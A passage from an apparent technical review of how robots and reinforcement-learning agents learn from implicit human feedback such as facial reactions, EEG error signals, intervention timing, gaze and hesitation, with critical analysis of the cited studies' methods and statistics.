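As when feedback is added to the reward, the right starting weight depends on the size of the task's rewards. In Arakawa and colleagues' simulated maze, the penalty was 0.01 points per step, so a step in the wrong direction and back lost 0.02. Feedback ranged from −1 to +1, so H could be up to 2 points higher for a wrong step than for the right one. If later rewards count in full, Q can outweigh such a mistake only once α_h falls below 0.01, which takes about 46,000 steps. Their second task, a simulated taxi, used the same weights but had a penalty of a full point per step, so an accurate Q could outweigh H almost from the start.

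### Late, missing and misread reactions

A program acted as the teacher in these simulations. In the maze, it gave +1 when the agent moved closer to the goal, with distance measured as if there were no walls, and −1 otherwise. In some runs, the feedback arrived up to two steps late. DQN-TAMER did not receive the length of each delay, so it applied each piece of feedback to all of the last three actions.

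Adding feedback directly to the task reward made the agent learn faster than plain DQN when the feedback was immediate, but not when it was late. DQN-TAMER still learned faster than plain DQN with late feedback. This doesn't necessarily show that separate estimates are better, because the agent that added feedback to its reward apparently made no allowance for delay, so it often applied feedback to the wrong action.

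Rarer feedback slowed every method and affected TAMER most, because TAMER learned only from feedback. When feedback stopped after 30 episodes, TAMER stopped improving, but DQN-TAMER kept learning from the task reward, which is useful because people often stop giving feedback.

Arakawa and colleagues used facial expressions to train a small robot car in a real maze, so their decoder's confusions of approval with disapproval were real rather than simulated. A camera filmed a person's face, and a neural network sorted the expressions into eight categories. The car treated "happy" as +1 and anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness as −1. The network reversed the sign of the feedback about 15% of the time. The researchers report that the car still learned well, but they give no success rate and no comparison with a car that ignored faces. If the person made the expressions to train the car,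 they were also explicit feedback.

### Brain signals as feedback

An error-related potential is a change in brain activity that follows a perceived error. Researchers record it from the scalp by electroencephalography (EEG), using a cap of electrodes. It can occur when people make a mistake, watch someone else make one, or give a command that a machine misunderstands. The response is implicit feedback because it is involuntary, but it is not a social cue because other people cannot see it.

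The decoder checks for this response in roughly the first second after each robot action and outputs "error" or "no error", or a probability of error. This output doesn't show what the robot should have done instead. It is also unreliable, so the designer has to decide how much weight to give it, as with a decoded frown.

Akinola, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals*, tested how accurate such a decoder has to be. Seven people watched a simulated wheeled robot navigate around obstacles. The robot moved every 1.5 seconds, and in 25 minutes the decoder labelled about 1,000 moves as right or wrong. The robot learned a rough policy from these labels. It then practised on its own with a sparse reward, following the rough policy in 80% of episodes at first and in none by halfway through training. The brain signals therefore served as a prior and did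 not change the robot's reward.

The researchers first simulated labels that were correct 55%, 60% or 70% of the time. At 60% or more, the robot learned about as well as with a carefully designed reward, whereas it learned almost nothing from the sparse reward alone. In live tests, the method worked for the five people whose decoders were 60% to 67% accurate and failed for the other two, whose decoders were 56% and 57% accurate.

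A decoder can thus be useful even if it is wrong a third of the time, provided the robot can later correct itself from the task reward. But the simulated labels were wrong at random, and a real decoder may misread some kinds of error more than others. In a maze game in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (Xu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020), the decoder detected 77% of errors in which the agent moved to the wrong square and 72% of those in which it stayed where it was.

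### Teaching a robot what gestures mean

In face valuing, an agent learned from button presses what a person's expressions meant. In *Errors in Human-Robot Interactions and Their Effects on Robot Learning* (2020), Kim, Kirchner and colleagues at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) used brain signals to teach a robot arm what a person's gestures meant. The gestures were deliberate commands, not judgements of the robot's behaviour, so the brain signal was the only feedback.

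Eight people took part. In each trial, the person gestured left, right or forward above a sensor, which described the hand with four numbers. The robot then chose one of four movements while the person watched. The robot received a reward of 1 if the decoder found no sign of an error in either of two overlapping stretches of the recording, and −0.25 otherwise. After 30 trials, people began using a fourth gesture, for "up".

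The robot chose movements with LinUCB, an algorithm that predicts each movement's reward from the four numbers. LinUCB adds a bonus to uncertain predictions and picks the movement with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as the robot tries a movement more often.

Errors in sensing the person's gesture and errors in decoding their reaction can each mislead this robot, but they can also cancel each other out. Suppose the person gestures left, but the sensor records "right" and the robot moves right, which is the correct response to the gesture it received. The person sees a mistake, and if the decoder detects their reaction, the robot gets a reward of −0.25 for a correct pairing of gesture and movement. If the decoder misses the reaction, the robot gets a reward of 1 and learns the correct pairing by luck. Both outcomes occurred in one participant's session.

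Kim and colleagues compared robots with and without prior knowledge. The table shows averages as percentages of all trials, judged by the gesture the person actually made.

| | Without prior knowledge | With prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong movements | 31.8 | 12.6 |
| Misread gestures | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Misread brain signals | 23.1 | 12.8 |
| – Errors the decoder missed | 15.3 | 4.0 |
| – False alarms | 7.8 | 8.9 |

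The difference in wrong movements is large, but the "prior knowledge" covered most of what the robot had to learn. Before the session, the researchers had trained the robot on the three original gestures with perfect feedback, which left only "up" to learn. All participants also did the sessions with prior knowledge first, so fatigue may have made their brain signals harder to read in the later sessions without it. One participant was too tired to continue after a single session without prior knowledge.

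Without prior knowledge, about a third of the errors the decoder reported were false alarms. With prior knowledge, the share rose to about half because the robot made fewer real mistakes. A robot that has nearly mastered its task should therefore give less weight to a reported error.

In the sessions without prior knowledge, the number of errors the decoder missed was closely correlated with the number of wrong movements (r = 0.93). Some correlation would be expected even if missed errors didn't hold back learning, because a robot that makes more mistakes gives the decoder more to miss. The share of errors missed is a fairer measure. Its correlation with wrong movements was 0.71 without prior knowledge, but with prior knowledge it was only 0.21, which was not statistically significant.

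### When a mistake earns a reward

Missed errors were especially harmful here because of the unequal rewards. If the decoder misses a share m of the errors, a wrong movement earns on average

m · 1 − (1 − m) · 0.25 = 1.25m − 0.25

The average reward for a wrong movement is positive whenever the decoder misses more than 20% of errors. Measured against the gesture the sensor recorded, which is the one the robot learns from, the decoder missed 35% of errors without prior knowledge and 19% with it. A wrong movement therefore earned about +0.19 on average without prior knowledge and about 0 with it. Correct movements earned about 0.8, so the robot could still learn to prefer them, but only after trying them. With rewards of +1 and −1, a wrong movement would have earned −0.30 on average without prior knowledge, which would have made the robot more likely to try something else.

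In one participant's session without prior knowledge, the decoder missed errors so often that the robot hardly learned. Kim and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people may come to expect a mistake the robot keeps repeating, which could change how their brains respond to it. If the response weakens, the robot would get the least feedback about the mistakes it keeps repeating.

The study made no comparison with buttons or with a separate task reward, so it tested neither claim. Teaching the robot only four gestures took considerable human effort. Each person first watched 540 robot movements to train the decoder, and a session of 120 trials took 32 minutes. Someone could have shown the robot the correct movements in four demonstrations, one for each gesture.

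### Robot arms and recorded brain signals

Two 2025 studies from Korea University used a harder task, in which a simulated multi-joint robot arm had to carry an object past obstacles. The first, *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, appeared in July and compared three rewards. The sparse reward covered only success and collisions, and the dense reward also scored how closely the arm followed an ideal path. The third combined task rewards with w(1 − p), where p is the decoder's probability that the person saw an error and w is the weight on brain feedback.

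In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts with brain feedback, 54% with the dense reward and none with the sparse reward. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 39 percentage points for brain feedback and 45 for the dense reward. Decoder accuracy was typically between 70% and 90%, but barely above chance for some people. Brain feedback led to higher final scores than the dense reward for some of the 12 people and lower scores for others.

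These people's brain signals came from a public dataset, recorded while they watched a different robot, and none of them saw the simulated arm. The researchers trained the decoder beforehand and then replayed the recordings during the arm's training. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, November 2025) used the same dataset.

Neither study explains how it matched a recording to a movement of the simulated arm. If a program first judged the movement and then picked a recording of the same type, the feedback was a noisy copy of the program's judgement. If it played the recordings in their original order, the feedback was unrelated to what the arm had just done. The July study found that even weak decoders helped, which the researchers took as a sign of robustness. But weak decoders would also help if the arm benefited from getting an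 extra reward at every step, whatever the recordings contained. Shuffling the recordings would test this, because the benefit should disappear if it depended on their content.

### Choosing the weight

Kim, Shin and Jang used a reward of α(0.5 − p), where p is the decoder's estimate of the probability that the person saw an error, so that an uninformative estimate of 0.5 adds nothing. They tested five values of the weight α.

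| Weight α | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sparse reward only) | 0.22 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.86 |

Performance seems to improve with a moderate weight and worsen with a high one. At a weight of 0.5, the arm had the fewest collisions but also the fewest successes, which the researchers attribute to excessive caution. They also conclude that small and moderate weights reduced collisions, but the arm collided more often at 0.1 and 0.2 than with the sparse reward alone.

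The gain from 0.22 to 0.37 is probably overstated because, as in the webcam study, it comes from the best of several weights, in this case 0.3 out of five. The standard deviation at that weight was 0.45. The paper doesn't report how many runs each figure represents, but a later test used five per person. With five independent runs per weight, the standard error would be about 0.2. The best of five equally good weights would then score about 0.23 above its true value on average, which is more than the reported gain of 0.15.

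For the later test, Kim, Shin and Jang kept the weight at 0.3 and trained the arm with each of the 12 people's decoders. With nearly all of the decoders, the arm learned faster than with the sparse reward. This is better evidence, since they did not choose a new weight for each person. The test still used the same task and dataset as the search for the weight, though, and the November paper gives no figures for decoder accuracy. In a stricter test, researchers would choose the weight using some people's recordings and measure the gain with other people's.

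The July study tested weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and 0.7 worked best. In November, however, a weight of 0.5 did worse than no brain feedback, although the weights are roughly comparable because the two reward formulas differ only by a constant at each step. The results possibly differ because the arm trained for longer in November, 250,000 steps instead of 150,000, and could learn more from the task reward itself. A noisy extra signal should then help less. The master's thesis by Kim (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, contains the same results as the July study, so it doesn't help explain the difference.

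The researchers also disagree about how the weight on human feedback should change during training. The July study suggests starting low and increasing it so that human preferences come through later. Arakawa and colleagues, Akinola and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues all reduced the influence of human feedback over time. Xu and colleagues started with a weight of 3, which fell below 1 after 88 episodes. Using data from two people, they found that this made learning faster and more stable than a constant weight of 1. Increasing the weight could make sense for preferences that the task reward omits, but none of these experiments measured such preferences.

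### Faster learning or less teaching

Xu and colleagues came closest to testing whether brain signals reduce explicit teaching. They asked online workers to watch an agent in a maze and press one key for correct moves and another for wrong ones. They excluded workers who labelled fewer than half of the moves. At one move every 1.5 seconds, the remaining workers correctly labelled 74% of the right moves and 53% of the wrong ones. A decoder using EEG signals from a separate group of 12 people correctly labelled 70% of the right moves and 73% of the wrong ones.

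The brain signals were better at catching mistakes, but the comparison is uneven. The workers were anonymous and unsupervised, while the EEG participants sat in a laboratory. Labelling every move is also an unusually demanding way to teach with buttons, and workers might have caught more mistakes if they had only had to press a button when they saw one. When moves came every half second, they caught 22% of mistakes, and their average comfort rating fell from 5.4 to 3.9 out of 7. The researchers report no comfort ratings for the EEG cap, so the study can't show that brain feedback is more comfortable.

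The brain feedback also wasn't clearly faster than the workers' presses. The decoder used about 800 milliseconds of recording per move, while the presses took an average of 364 milliseconds for right moves and 539 for wrong ones.

Xu and colleagues also report that their method needed 76% fewer feedback labels than a version that read the person's brain at every training step. This figure does not compare the method with button teaching. The average fell from about 2,070 labels to 506, which at the experiment's speed reduced watching time from 52 minutes to 13. With this feedback, the agent learned 2.25 times as fast as it did without any.

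| Study | Source of the reactions | Faster than a sparse task reward? | Less explicit teaching? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arakawa and colleagues | Simulated teacher, plus one demonstration with a real face | Tested in simulation | Not tested |
| Akinola and colleagues | 7 live users | Tested | Not tested |
| Xu and colleagues | 5 people watching the games | Tested | Partly tested, with different people using keys |
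| Kim, Kirchner and colleagues | 8 live users | Not tested | Not tested |
| *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* | Recordings of 12 people watching another robot | Tested | Not tested |
| Kim, Shin and Jang | Recordings from the same dataset | Tested | Not tested |

By a rough calculation, 1,000 brain-signal labels that are 60% accurate carry as much information as about 55 button presses that are 90% accurate, if errors are independent and right and wrong moves are equally common. At 67% accuracy, the labels match about 160 presses. Akinola's participants each spent about 55 minutes on practice, calibration, testing and feedback. Pressing a button 160 times may well be easier than wearing an EEG cap for an hour, but the brain signal may be worth the trouble for someone who can't press a button, even if it takes longer.

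More recent work tries to reduce the time people spend giving brain feedback. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) describes a model that predicts the brain's response from images of a driving scene and adds the prediction to the car's reward. People still have to provide the original recordings, but nobody has to wear a cap while the car trains. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) also uses a limited set of earlier recordings, in this case of blood flow in the brain, to adjust the reward, the Q estimates and the priority given to past attempts during learning. If recordings from a few people prove useful for many robots, the effort per robot could become small, but the robots would be learning from other people's reactions instead of their own users'.

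## Silence, gaze and timing alongside demonstrations and corrections

Unlike a decoded brain signal, a demonstration or physical correction shows the robot the right action, so a cue has less to add. Suppose the robot carries an open jar of sauce too close to the edge of the counter, and the person pushes its arm inwards. The push shows where the arm should go from there, but not when the path first became a problem, how serious the mistake was, or whether the person was worried about the edge or about a phone lying next to it. Researchers have tried to learn more from when people step in, what they leave uncorrected, and where they look.

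### Leaving the robot alone

*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) introduced Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), and a longer paper, *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021), gives the full method. A person watches a robot and can take over at any time. Taking over counts as explicit feedback, and leaving the robot alone counts as implicit feedback because EIL assumes that the person would have stepped in if the robot's behaviour had not been good enough.

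The program learns a score Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s. Here Q is a cost, so the robot chooses the action with the lowest score. Each recorded step puts a constraint on Q:

| Recorded step | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Robot in control, well before a takeover | Q(s, a) ≤ B |
| Robot in control, just before a takeover | Q(s, a) > B |
| Person in control | Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′ |

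Spencer and colleagues set B, the threshold between good enough and bad, at 0. They tested EIL on a small self-driving car and counted the last 15 steps before a takeover as bad. The car planned 15 steps ahead, so by then it had usually already chosen the bad course.

The program turns the constraints into a loss, which is 0 when Q satisfies them and grows with each violation:

ℓ_B = max(0, Q(s, a) − B) for good-enough steps, and max(0, B − Q(s, a)) for bad ones

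ℓ_C = Σ max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) for the person's own steps, summed over the other actions a′

total loss = ℓ_B + λ · ℓ_C

ℓ_B comes from the timing of the takeover and ℓ_C from what the person then did. The weight λ was 1. Suppose the person steers left, and Q is currently 0.5 for left, 0.1 for straight on and 0.9 for right. Only "straight on" wrongly has a lower cost than "left", so ℓ_C is 0.4. If Q is 0.3 for a step that the person let pass, ℓ_B is 0.3 for that step. The designer has to rule out one useless solution, because a Q of exactly 0 for every action also gives a loss of 0. Requiring a small margin on each side of the threshold would do this.

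An earlier method, HG-DAgger, learns only from the steps where the person is in control, which amounts to using ℓ_C alone. Spencer and colleagues give a small example of how this can fail. A robot may learn to steer back perfectly from the edge of the track but not to stay away from it, because the person never demonstrated what to do at the point where the robot turned towards the edge. ℓ_C is then 0 even though the person has to keep stepping in, but ℓ_B penalises the turn towards the edge.

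In the test with the real car and a human driver, the car had to learn a right turn without hitting anything.

| Method | Steps by the person before collisions stopped | All steps before collisions stopped | Jerkiness of the final steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

Learning from silence as well as corrections, as EIL does, made the final steering 38% less jerky but did not save the teacher work. With HG-DAgger, which uses corrections alone, the car stopped colliding after half as many steps in total and needed less driving from the person. However, it wove from side to side, probably because it had learned mostly from abrupt recoveries. In simulation, EIL needed fewer steps in total and fewer from the expert, but the simulated expert stepped in whenever its own score crossed a fixed threshold, just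 as EIL assumes.

### Stricter with a better robot

Real people don't seem to keep a fixed threshold for correcting a robot. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put a coloured shape into the matching hole. They could push the arm elsewhere whenever they chose. The robot headed for the right hole in 75% of attempts for half of the participants, and in 25% for the other half.

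The researchers also varied how the arm moved. Some people saw short, direct movements. Others saw legible motion, which exaggerates the direction early so that an observer can guess the target sooner, or misleading motion, which first headed for other holes. Each of the six combinations had ten participants. Participants believed the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded, but the robot followed a script and everyone received the full payment.

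People corrected the better robot sooner and let fewer of its failures pass, although the researchers had expected them to trust it and correct it later.

| | Robot right in 25% of attempts | Robot right in 75% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds before a correction, direct motion | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| Seconds before a correction, legible motion | 14.8 | 13.6 |
| Path remaining at the correction, direct motion | 4.6% | 14.2% |
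| Path remaining at the correction, legible motion | 4.4% | 16.1% |
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect more of a competent robot and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. They found no evidence that legible motion led to earlier or more accurate corrections. Their timing tests treat about 1,950 corrections from only 60 people as independent, so those p-values overstate the evidence. The tests on missed and unnecessary corrections compare one rate per person, so they are more trustworthy.

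These results raise two problems for EIL. People let the poorly performing robot finish about 95% of its path before correcting it, so a program that counts only the last few steps as bad may count much of a wrong path as good enough. And if people become stricter as a robot improves, their early silences reflect a lower standard than they now have. EIL keeps all its old data, so it would still count those silences as approval. The study compared different people supervising different robots, though, so it doesn't show that one person's standard rises over time.

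### How much silence is worth

Silence can also mean that the person wasn't paying attention. Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that supervising a robot takes alertness, and two of their simulations are relevant, though neither had an expert who looked away for a while. In one, they varied how readily the simulated expert stepped in. An expert who almost never did so gave the car too little feedback to learn from, while one who stepped in constantly had to do more of the driving. In the other, the expert gave similar situations very different scores. EIL learned quickly at first but then stopped improving. HG-DAgger also stopped improving, even though it doesn't learn from silence, so misread silence can't be the whole explanation.

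In the 2025 correction study, silence from people watching a robot was evidence that it had succeeded. People left 98.0% of the poor robot's successes and 11.3% of its failures alone, so silence was 8.7 times as likely after a success as after a failure. That makes silence nearly as informative as the "good job" button in the earlier example, which had a ratio of 9 to 1. For the better robot, the ratio for silence was about 32 to 1.

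How reliably silence signals approval also depends on how often the robot fails. The poor robot was heading for failure in 48 of its 64 attempts, so people missed about 5 failures and left about 16 successes alone. By this calculation, about 26% of the attempts that people left alone were failures, compared with 1% for the better robot. But Wang and colleagues report 4.1% for the poor robot and 7.1% for the better one, and advise more caution in treating silence as approval when a robot is highly competent. Those percentages don't fit the study's design or its other results, which instead support more caution when a robot is less competent.

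These participants stood next to the robot and expected to be paid for its successes. Suppose instead that someone looks away during half of the poorly performing robot's attempts and never steps in on those. The ratio falls from 8.7 to 1.8, so their silence is about as informative as one decoded frown in the pizza example. If someone checks their phone for ten seconds, EIL also counts every step in that time as separately approved, which is the same mistake as counting ten frames of one frown as ten frowns. A camera could let the robot use gaze as a confidence weight and ignore silence when the person isn't looking at it.

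Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, treat silence as a matter of probability. Their model assumes that people compare what they would do themselves with what they expect the robot to do, and step in if the difference is worth the effort:

P(step in) = Φ(d − c)

Here d is how much better the person's own action would be, c is the effort of stepping in, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If c is 1, a person steps in with a probability of 0.16 when the robot is doing what they would do (d = 0), 0.31 when it is making a small mistake (d = 0.5) and 0.98 when it is making a serious one (d = 3). Silence is then 37 times as likely when there is no mistake as when there is a serious one, but only 1.2 times as likely as when there is a small one. This makes silence good evidence that the robot isn't making a serious mistake, but almost no evidence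 that it isn't making the kind of minor mistake that Candon's pizza maker let pass.

In a test with one person, a real robot arm had to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole. After four rounds of three attempts each, it succeeded 80% of the time with MILE, while HG-DAgger and the other imitation methods hardly improved. In a study with ten people, MILE's model was better than a neural network at predicting when they would step in. But MILE has no term for inattention, so it treats someone who has looked away as if they saw no reason to step in.

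### Reading the timing and force of a correction

The timing of a correction can also help the robot work out what the person wants. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026), a neural network first learns when people tend to correct a movement, depending on which target is right. The robot then applies Bayes' rule to the moment when someone stepped in. Suppose the probability of stepping in at about that moment is 0.3 if the red hole is the right target and 0.1 if the blue one is. If both targets were equally likely beforehand, the probability of red rises to 0.75. If the first push also favours red by 0.6 to 0.4, it rises to 0.82.

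Timing helped the robot infer the goal early in a correction. It added little once the person had finished moving the arm, presumably because the final position already showed most of what they wanted.

A follow-up, *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026), used 876 corrections from 120 people. One model learned from how people changed the robot's path. A second learned from the robot's movement before they stepped in, assuming that people liked it less and less as the correction approached. Some versions assumed that people liked the movement more at first. The first model was particularly good at inferring the goal, and the second did well at predicting when people would step in. Combining the two with equal weight worked well for both purposes, even for people whose data wasn't used to train the models. These tests measured predictions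 from recordings, so they don't show whether a robot that uses timing needs fewer corrections.

The 2025 study suggests caution with such models. An early correction may mean that the mistake was obvious or that the robot usually performs well, so the robot should consider its own recent record. A late correction might also come from someone who was unsure.

Force is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues measured the effort of a correction by adding up the twisting force people applied to the robot's joints. Greater effort correlated weakly with a more precise final position. With the poor robot, the correlation was weaker for legible than for direct motion (p = 0.0075). The study did not test whether people push harder when a mistake is more serious. The total also depends on how long the push lasts, so a high value may only mean the right hole was far away.

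A takeover does not always show the best action, although EIL's third constraint assumes it does. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and tended to step in when it stalled. Their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, which suggests that corrections should be treated as loose guidance. All eight had used remote controls for robots before, so beginners might do worse.

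### Where the demonstrator looked

A recorded demonstration includes everything in the camera's view, so a robot that imitates it may learn from the wrong part of the image. The demonstrator's gaze can show which part mattered. Saran, Short and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, used gaze as an added signal while training agents to play Atari games. The trained agents played without gaze data.

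Their simplest version builds on behavioural cloning, in which a neural network learns to predict the demonstrator's action a from the image s. They added a second term to its loss:

loss = −(1 − α) · log π(a | s) + α · CGL

CGL = Σ g · log(g / f)

π(a | s) is the probability that the network gives to the demonstrator's action. For each part of the image, g is the share of human gaze that falls on it and f is the share of the network's activity there. The weight α sets how much gaze counts. If the demonstrator looks only at the ball, CGL is simply −log f for the ball. It is 2.30 if the ball gets 10% of the network's activity, 0.69 at 50% and 0 at 100%.

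Saran and colleagues meant to penalise the network only for missing what the person looked at, because people can also use things they remember without looking at them. But the network's shares of activity add up to 1, so activity elsewhere raises the loss by leaving less for what the person looked at. With a high α, the network may therefore ignore something useful that the demonstrator remembered without looking at it.

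With 15 minutes of demonstrations per game, adding gaze raised scores by 95% on average and improved them in 19 of the 20 games. With 300 minutes, the average gain was 86%, and scores improved in all 20 games. An older method that fed gaze into the network as an extra input gained 10% with 15 minutes. Saran and colleagues also added gaze to T-REX, which learns a reward function from ranked demonstrations. With 30 minutes of data, the average gain was 390%, with a standard error of 204 percentage points. Scores did not improve in five games, so a few large gains must account for much of the average.

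To check whether gaze merely pointed to moving objects, the researchers replaced it with a map of motion on the screen. Motion helped too, but less on average. The gains may still be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose α from seven values, while plain behavioural cloning had no equivalent setting to tune. The method needs no extra demonstrations, but it does need extra data, because the gaze maps came from a model trained on recordings of human players.

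More recently, *GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found a gain on real robots. The study recorded where 20 people looked on a screen while they steered a robot by remote control through 12,000 demonstrations. The robot's policy was a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction. During training, a term like CGL drew the network's attention towards where people had looked. Across 18 tasks with 100 attempts each, the success rate rose from 48.1% to 58.6% with the same demonstrations, and it rose on every task.

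On six of the tasks, the researchers also varied the weight and the source of the gaze.

| Training | Average success on six tasks |
|---|---|
| No gaze | 59.5% |
| Real gaze, weight 0.001 | 73.5% |
| Real gaze, weight 0.01 | 58.0% |
| Real gaze, weight 10 | 38.0% |
| Computer-predicted gaze | 67.2% |

The weight has to be small, as even 0.01 removed the benefit. The gain on these six tasks may be slightly inflated because it comes from the best of the weights tested on them, but the gain on the other 12 tasks was still 8.8 percentage points. Predicted gaze, from a program that estimates where people will look in an image, gave more than half of the gain without an eye tracker on the demonstrator.

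Gaze is a safer signal to add than a smile interpreted as feedback because the robot doesn't use gaze to judge whether an action was good. If a demonstrator glances at the clock, the network may focus on the wrong thing, but the demonstration still shows the right action. The person also does nothing extra apart from calibrating the eye tracker, so if the robot learns more from the same demonstrations, the person spends less effort per skill.

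### Faces and voices with corrections

Much less research adds faces or voices to demonstrations and corrections. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) describes an algorithm that adds the demonstrator's tone of voice to demonstrations, but the tests used three simulated games. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) used a neck-worn camera to detect robot errors from people's facial reactions, but did not combine these with corrections.

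The closest live system, in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, combined reactions with spoken error reports. If more than half of a four-second stretch of video looked like a reaction to an error, and the robot had just been moving, it paused and asked something like "Is everything going according to plan?" If the person confirmed a problem, the robot apologised and ran a preprogrammed recovery routine. It did not learn a better policy from what people told it, though they often volunteered the right action, such as which box an item belonged in.

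The study's timing data offer limited evidence on whether a reaction could mark the start of a problem earlier than a deliberate report. In an assembly task, the system detected reactions an average of 7.7 seconds after an error and spoken reports after 9.8 seconds. In a packing task, it detected reactions after 5.4 seconds and reports after 4.0, but this difference was not statistically significant. The reactions and reports followed different errors, so neither comparison shows how much sooner the system would detect a facial reaction than a spoken report of the same error.

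No published study appears to have tested a robot that learns live from both facial reactions and physical corrections. A system like EIL, which counts a fixed 15 steps before a takeover as bad, could instead use a wince to decide how many steps to count. It would have to allow for reactions to things other than the robot's behavior, such as a person grimacing at their own clumsy demonstration.

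## Hesitation and response time as confidence weights

When a person answers a robot's question, the answer is explicit feedback, and how they give it can be implicit feedback. Suppose the robot asks, "Cheese before pepperoni?" The person says "yes" at once one evening, but on another they frown, say "um" and take four seconds to say "yes". The robot has reason to rely more on the quick answer.

When hesitation is used as a confidence weight, it can weaken the answer but not reverse it. Suppose quick answers match the person's preference 90% of the time and hesitant ones 60%. A quick "yes" then adds 2.20 to the log-odds that the person prefers cheese first, and a hesitant "yes" adds 0.41.

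One quick answer can outweigh several hesitant ones. Five hesitant "yes" answers add 2.03 and one quick "no" subtracts 2.20, so the robot would put the pepperoni first. That is sensible if the person hesitated out of doubt, but not if they were just tired on those five evenings. The weighting therefore works only if the robot detects doubt correctly and doubtful answers are less reliable than confident ones.

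### Detecting doubt in an answer

In *Are You Sure?*, Scherf, Gasche and colleagues (2024) tested whether a program can detect doubt from a webcam and a microphone. They asked 27 people 30 questions in each of three conditions. In the first, a human asked which of two fruits was heavier, and in the second, a two-armed robot with an animated face asked the same kind of question. In the third, a tablet showed two images for one second, and people said which contained more white dots. After each answer, people rated how certain they were, and the researchers reduced the ratings to "certain" or "uncertain".

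The program measured response time, facial movements, gaze, head movements and voice, from the end of the question until one second after the answer began. The researchers always tested it on someone whose answers they had not used for training. For comparison, ten human observers judged the same recordings without knowing the questions.

| Basis for the judgement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Face | 0.563 |
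| Head movements | 0.603 |
| Gaze | 0.612 |
| Voice | 0.625 |
| All of these together | 0.658 |
| Human observers | 0.696 |
| Response time | 0.713 |
| Response time and all other cues | 0.725 |

The full combination, the best of several that the researchers tried, was more accurate than the human observers (p = 0.005). Response time alone did almost as well as the full combination, and the difference between them was not significant (p = 0.241). People took 2.98 seconds on average to give uncertain answers and 1.69 seconds to give certain ones.

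The best cue varied from person to person. With one participant, response time was right 78% of the time, while both the human observers and the other cues did worse than chance. With another, response time was right 63% of the time and the other cues 83%. The program scaled each measurement to the range of that person's answers in the same condition, which a robot couldn't do with someone new.

People felt less observed by the robot than by the human (3.15 versus 5.04 on a seven-point scale), and they smiled less at it. Most cues linked to doubt, including response time, did not differ clearly between the two. The program's accuracy did not differ significantly either (72% with the robot and 69% with the human). One participant said she tended to show her uncertainty to avoid embarrassment, so some hesitation may be a deliberate signal.

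An imperfect detector should change the weights less than a perfect one. Suppose half of a person's answers are doubtful, doubtful answers are right 60% of the time and confident ones 90%, as in the cheese example, and the detector classifies 73% of each kind correctly. The answers it marks as doubtful are then right 68% of the time and the others 82%. Their weights should be 0.76 and 1.51, instead of the 0.41 and 2.20 for a perfect detector. The 60% is an assumption, because Scherf and colleagues compared the cues with people's own ratings of certainty and do not report how often doubtful answers were wrong.

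### Deciding whether to follow advice

An earlier study did build a learning method around such doubts. In 2022, Scherf, Turan and Koert, in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, proposed LUNAA, a method for robots that get rewards from their task and advice from a person about what to do next. For each situation and advised action, the program calculates how far to trust the advice:

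trust = min(c, o, b)

All three numbers run from 0 to 1. The consistency c is 1 if the person gave the same advice on each of the last ten occasions, and 0 if they gave it on five or fewer. The number o is high if the robot has earned a high total reward in an episode where it received this advice. The behavioural certainty b falls when the person answers slowly or their face moves a lot.

The robot rejects the advice with a probability of at least 1 − trust and follows its own policy. Suppose the person has recommended the same box eight times out of ten, so c is 0.6, and o is 0.9. Without behavioural cues, the robot would reject the advice 40% of the time. If a long pause lowers b to 0.3, it rejects the advice 70% of the time. Rejection also becomes more likely as training goes on, because the program relies more on the robot's own policy.

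Behavioural cues matter most when someone keeps making the same mistake, because their advice is then consistent. In a simulated maze, the advice was correct everywhere except on one square, where it was always wrong in the same way. LUNAA learned more slowly than an agent that received no advice when it had no behavioural cues, but faster when it had simulated cues that were wrong 5% of the time. It kept this advantage even when the cues made half of the correct advice look uncertain, but lost it when they made half of the incorrect advice look certain.

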